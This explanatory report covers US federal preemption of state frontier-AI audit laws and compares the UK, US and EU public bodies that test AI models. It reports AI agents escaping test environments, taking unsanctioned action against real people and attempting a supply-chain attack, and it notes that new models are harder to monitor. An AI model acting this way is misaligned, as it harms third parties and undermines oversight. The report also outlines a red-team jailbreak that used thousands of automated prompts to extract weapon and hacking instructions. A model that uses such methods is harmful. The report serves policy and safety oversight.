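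In June 2026, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to drop the preemption clause from the discussion draft, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. They feared that technology companies would use the clause in court to get other state measures struck down. One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have required safety plans and incident reports. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again. Utah is considering mandatory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors, Keith reports.

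As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws such as those on fraud. They could probably keep whistleblower protections too, since these fall outside the three areas. According to Saxena, Trahan's office has said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies and states could still argue over what counts as a new obligation.

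In July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) described this preemption as matched to the functions that the bill takes over. The match isn't exact, because the ban would protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties would apply only above 10^26 operations. The federal government would not require a safety framework from a developer just below that line, and states could not require one either. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. If the bill passed, the company might not need an audit at all.

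Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) says the aim is a harmonised approach rather than preemption for its own sake, and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the effects of auditing a few very large developers. The small businesses Schruers is concerned about would not need these audits.

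To avoid duplicate audits, the Illinois Act lets state officials designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incidents. A developer that follows that law counts as complying in Illinois, so it would need only one audit. The state could withdraw the designation if Congress weakened the federal rules.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline that would make the bill a federal floor, overriding only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. According to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarise, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

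A floor, which would let states keep more protective laws, would preserve all or most of the Illinois audit requirement, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois covers some companies that the July bill leaves out, but its fines are far smaller and its officials see less of the audit report. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

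Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, would also reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would set minimum federal standards and let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senate negotiators, however, were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

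Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote of the full House in December. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have.

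The move to a floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, makes those votes harder to find. The bill offered Republicans and technology companies preemption in return for audits, and a floor removes most of that preemption. It is also hard to reconcile with the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House asked Congress for in March. But Democrats now have less need to accept a ceiling, and a bill that kept one would probably lose many of them.

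In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Unless Congress acts, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will be those that Illinois requires from 2028, and the auditors will not have to judge whether a 70% threshold is safe.

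## Government bodies that test models themselves

A government can also have its own staff test the model to find out whether a 70% threshold is safe. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that could do this. Britain's is well funded but has no power over developers. The EU's has wide powers but has barely begun to use them. The American body has little money and relies on developers' cooperation.

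### Three bodies compared

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office is a regulator.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information and access; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
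| Access before release | Voluntary, and common | Voluntary agreements with five developers | No routine access |
| Staff and budget | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | About $10 million in 2026 | 71 people in the two main units |
| Computing | Priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion | About 380 rented H100s, if it bought nothing else | Can require the developer to provide enough |
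| What it publishes | Many test results and methods, but not all its research | Some evaluations, including joint ones with Britain | Guidance and notices about enforcement |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The figure for CAISI's budget comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the number of chips assumes a rental price of $3 an hour. CAISI also has to pay its staff, so it could afford far fewer chips than that. Having few chips matters less when a developer lets CAISI test a model on the developer's machines.

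Testing a model on a small computing budget can make it look safer than it is, because an agent that fails at a task after an hour may succeed if the tester pays for ten more. In July 2026 the British institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

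Voluntary access can work quickly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. It published its findings six days after the announcement. But Anthropic chose who got access, and institutes in other countries had no right to test the model.

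It is less clear how much the institute learns about how companies build their models. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that companies do not tell its researchers how they train the top models. Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret. In that case the institute would struggle to tell whether a model had seen the test questions during training.

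The AI Office's two main units deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Even so, Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

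### One test, from access to repair

In spring 2026 the British institute's red team, which attacks models as a malicious user would, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI took part voluntarily.

The New York Times describes how the team attacked a model that the newspaper agreed not to name. Four experts asked it for the ingredients of a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and instructions. The team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's model and obtain hacking advice.

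The team shares such findings with the company. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back, and that they strengthen their systems as a result. The New York Times does not report which safeguards OpenAI changed or whether the team's attack still worked afterwards.

A safeguard that takes six hours of expert work to break offers some protection against a casual user, but much less against a criminal group, which could spend weeks on an attack and then sell it to others.

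OpenAI could have refused to take part in the test, supplied a different version of the model or left the weakness unfixed. The institute could warn ministers and the security services, but it could not order a fix or delay a release. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, and companies have still released those models.

The AI Security Institute has also had a serious accident. It disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test in 2026. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on. The institute has tightened its security and says that work remains. Its disclosure was candid, but it was still assessing itself. Public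 testers that handle dangerous models need outside inspection as much as companies do.

### What the EU has been able to demand since August

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Suppose the rival company with the 70% threshold sells its model in Europe, and EU officials doubt that the threshold is safe. They could proceed in four steps:

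1. Request information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's official text, officials can ask for the company's documentation and anything else they need to judge whether it complies. They have to state their purpose and set a deadline.
2. Evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model if the company's answers are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a formal alert from its expert panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
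3. Require corrections. Under Article 93, as Christoph explains, the company may have to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
4. Impose a fine. *Article 101* sets the limit at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the company gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a required correction.

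Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models goes further than any access METR negotiated with Anthropic or OpenAI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to ask for the model's weights, the machines that host it and every level of access the company's own employees have. Officials can set a minimum speed for the service, so a developer can't obstruct a test with a slow connection. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal their questions, so it can't train the next model to pass.

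The experts who run these tests should be independent of the industry. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. Most organisations that know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. The rules do not ban such ties, so the experts' independence will depend largely on how strictly the Commission judges them.

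In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would require an imminent catastrophic risk but no breach of the law.

The maximum fine for the San Francisco company, with $2 billion in turnover, would be $60 million. That is 60 times California's maximum for a violation, but a fifth of the $300 million that the company in the invented example gained by hiding a bad result. The limit is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it is a smaller threat to a company growing several-fold a year. Losing the European market would usually cost a large developer much more than the fine.

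### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about safety, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

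The Commission then focused mainly on the break-ins by AI agents. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them in October and sent more specific questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

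Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no fine or market restriction against either company over the break-ins.

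The companies may have a good legal defence. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the AI Act exempts research and that both sets of break-ins began during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not cover a test but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. OpenAI can't argue that only unreleased models took part, because some of its agents ran on a model that was already on sale.

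If the Commission loses that argument, it will have a strong right to examine products but only a weak one to examine the experiments that come before them. Companies increasingly keep their most powerful models for internal use, so the Commission could miss some of the models that most need checking.

A group of advocacy organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has written an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has the legal power to check many such claims, but it needs people and equipment to do so.

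### The White House considers vetting models

In early May 2026, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would have developed the options. Under one option, the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence would have overseen reviews, although a bad review would not necessarily have blocked a model's release.

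The next day CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a review without consequences is not oversight, and that companies should not help design a review of their own products. She is right that such a system would depend on goodwill. But even reviewers who can't block a model could warn hospitals and banks before they install it.

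The halt to the launch of Anthropic's Fable in June showed that the government can hold back a model without a permanent vetting system. But as of early December, federal law still did not require developers to submit their models for review before release.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and said that third-party audits alone are not enough, amuse on X reports. As of December, his proposal had not become law. The FRONTIER Act would have government-licensed private bodies assess models instead. Under Gottheimer's approach, developers could not replace a strict assessor, but the government would need a far larger staff than CAISI can afford. If a shortage of reviewers delayed releases for months, developers would press for exceptions. The newsletter's demands for private assessors, such as published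 waiting times and written reasons for a rejection, could apply equally well to a government reviewer.

### A shutdown power without routine testing

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) covers the response to serious AI incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

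The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. Training with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, takes about 70 million hours on an H100 at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. At $3 an hour, that costs about $210 million, so the bill's threshold is roughly half as high. But the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model might not be covered when it goes on sale, depending on how officials define a system.

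The bill also might not cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. It counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to other people. The attack began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

A shutdown power is useful even if nobody tests the model in advance, because it forces companies to build and maintain a way to switch the model off. But the power gives officials little help in deciding when to use it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

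### Public testers and private auditors

A tester's power to demand access comes from the law rather than from public ownership. A company that refuses access to the Commission risks a fine, whereas METR, a private auditor, had to negotiate what it could see and publish. But a statute can also give a private auditor the right to see records, as in Illinois, and the British institute has no such right even though it belongs to the state.

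Governments have a clearer advantage when testing requires classified knowledge. A tester may need details that governments keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. The British institute works with national security agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A private auditor could hire people with security clearances but would still need the government to share the information.

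Taxpayers pay for public testing, so the tester doesn't lose income by giving an AI company bad news. In Britain and the United States, though, companies can withdraw access to their models, which gives them some of the influence that a paying client would have.

Hiring is harder for governments. The British institute pays at most £145,000 a year to staff below its senior leaders, and some employees turned down offers worth millions to work there. It has still recruited over 100 technical staff. But people who treat the work as a temporary "tour of duty" may later want jobs at the companies they test. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, dealt with a related conflict of interest by selling his early stake in Anthropic, whose value has since risen enormously.

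Politics can quickly change a public tester's work. The Trump administration reorganised the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which concentrates on national security and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway reports that industry sources told The New York Times the institute had been "sidelined". The EU faces pressure from the US. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could start a similar dispute.

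Secrecy also makes government testing harder to trust. The British institute shares some research only with certain government agencies and companies. Instructions for a weapon should stay secret, but if the public never learns that a model failed a test, it cannot ask why officials did nothing. A private auditor's report can be just as secret.

A government may also want its own AI industry to win. The United States has made technological dominance official policy, so a finding that a Chinese model is weaker than American ones would be convenient for CAISI. In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was weaker than American models at hacking. The British institute's involvement makes the result more credible, although Britain is an American ally. Because the model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can test it again,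 and this protects against bias better than either government's reputation does. The most capable American models can't be checked this way because their weights aren't public.

Public testers are therefore best suited to dangers that involve secret knowledge and to cases where a company refuses to cooperate. Private auditors can more easily supply the many people needed to read records, interview staff and examine every release, though each group has ties to someone with a stake in the result.

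### Re-checking a sample of private audits

A government could combine the two by letting private auditors examine every release and repeating some of their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and a licensed auditor examines all 20. The auditor sends each report and the underlying records to a public agency. The agency picks four of the audits at random, only after it has received them. It then repeats the main tests on the same version of each model, with questions that neither the company nor the auditor has seen.

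If each re-check cost $1 million, the agency would spend $4 million a year. That is less than 5% of the British institute's budget but 40% of CAISI's.

The threat of a re-check can influence all 20 audits. Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $1 million by softening a report, but would lose a licence worth $20 million if the agency caught it. The agency re-checks one audit in five and spots a softened report half the time, so the auditor has a 10% chance of losing its licence. Its expected loss is $2 million, which is more than the client is worth, so it does better to report honestly. Softening the report would become profitable if the chance of being caught fell below 5%, for instance because the agency lacked the skill to find the problem.

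The agency should recheck some audits even if the lottery doesn't select them. If intelligence officials know of a new way to misuse a model, the agency should test for it directly, because it can't expect an auditor to find a danger that the government has kept secret.

Two honest teams can get different scores, so an auditor should not lose its licence over a reasonable choice of method. If the auditor measured 35% on the virus test and the agency measured 50%, the agency may simply have used more computing power, so both should record how much they used.

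The company would have to keep an exact copy of the model, with its settings and safeguards, until the re-check ended. Otherwise it could change a filter and make the comparison worthless. Inspectors would also have to be able to run the copy, unlike the model that OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face break-in.

The existing bodies would need changes to do this work. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only when the information it has is insufficient, and a company might argue that a routine lottery doesn't meet that condition. Britain would need a law that gives its institute access. The institute also helps companies improve their safeguards, so it should use a separate team to re-check audits of those safeguards. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let officials order extra assessments, but CAISI would need a much larger budget to carry them out itself.

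### Little is binding across borders

Governments already compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU, according to Christoph. Shared methods could save a developer from repeating the same test for each government. The network's work on methods does not give members the right to inspect one another's companies.

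Political agreements are no stronger. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

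Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU has renewed its push for a global pact since the US midterm elections. Either could eventually lead countries to accept inspections from one another. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign even the Paris Call.
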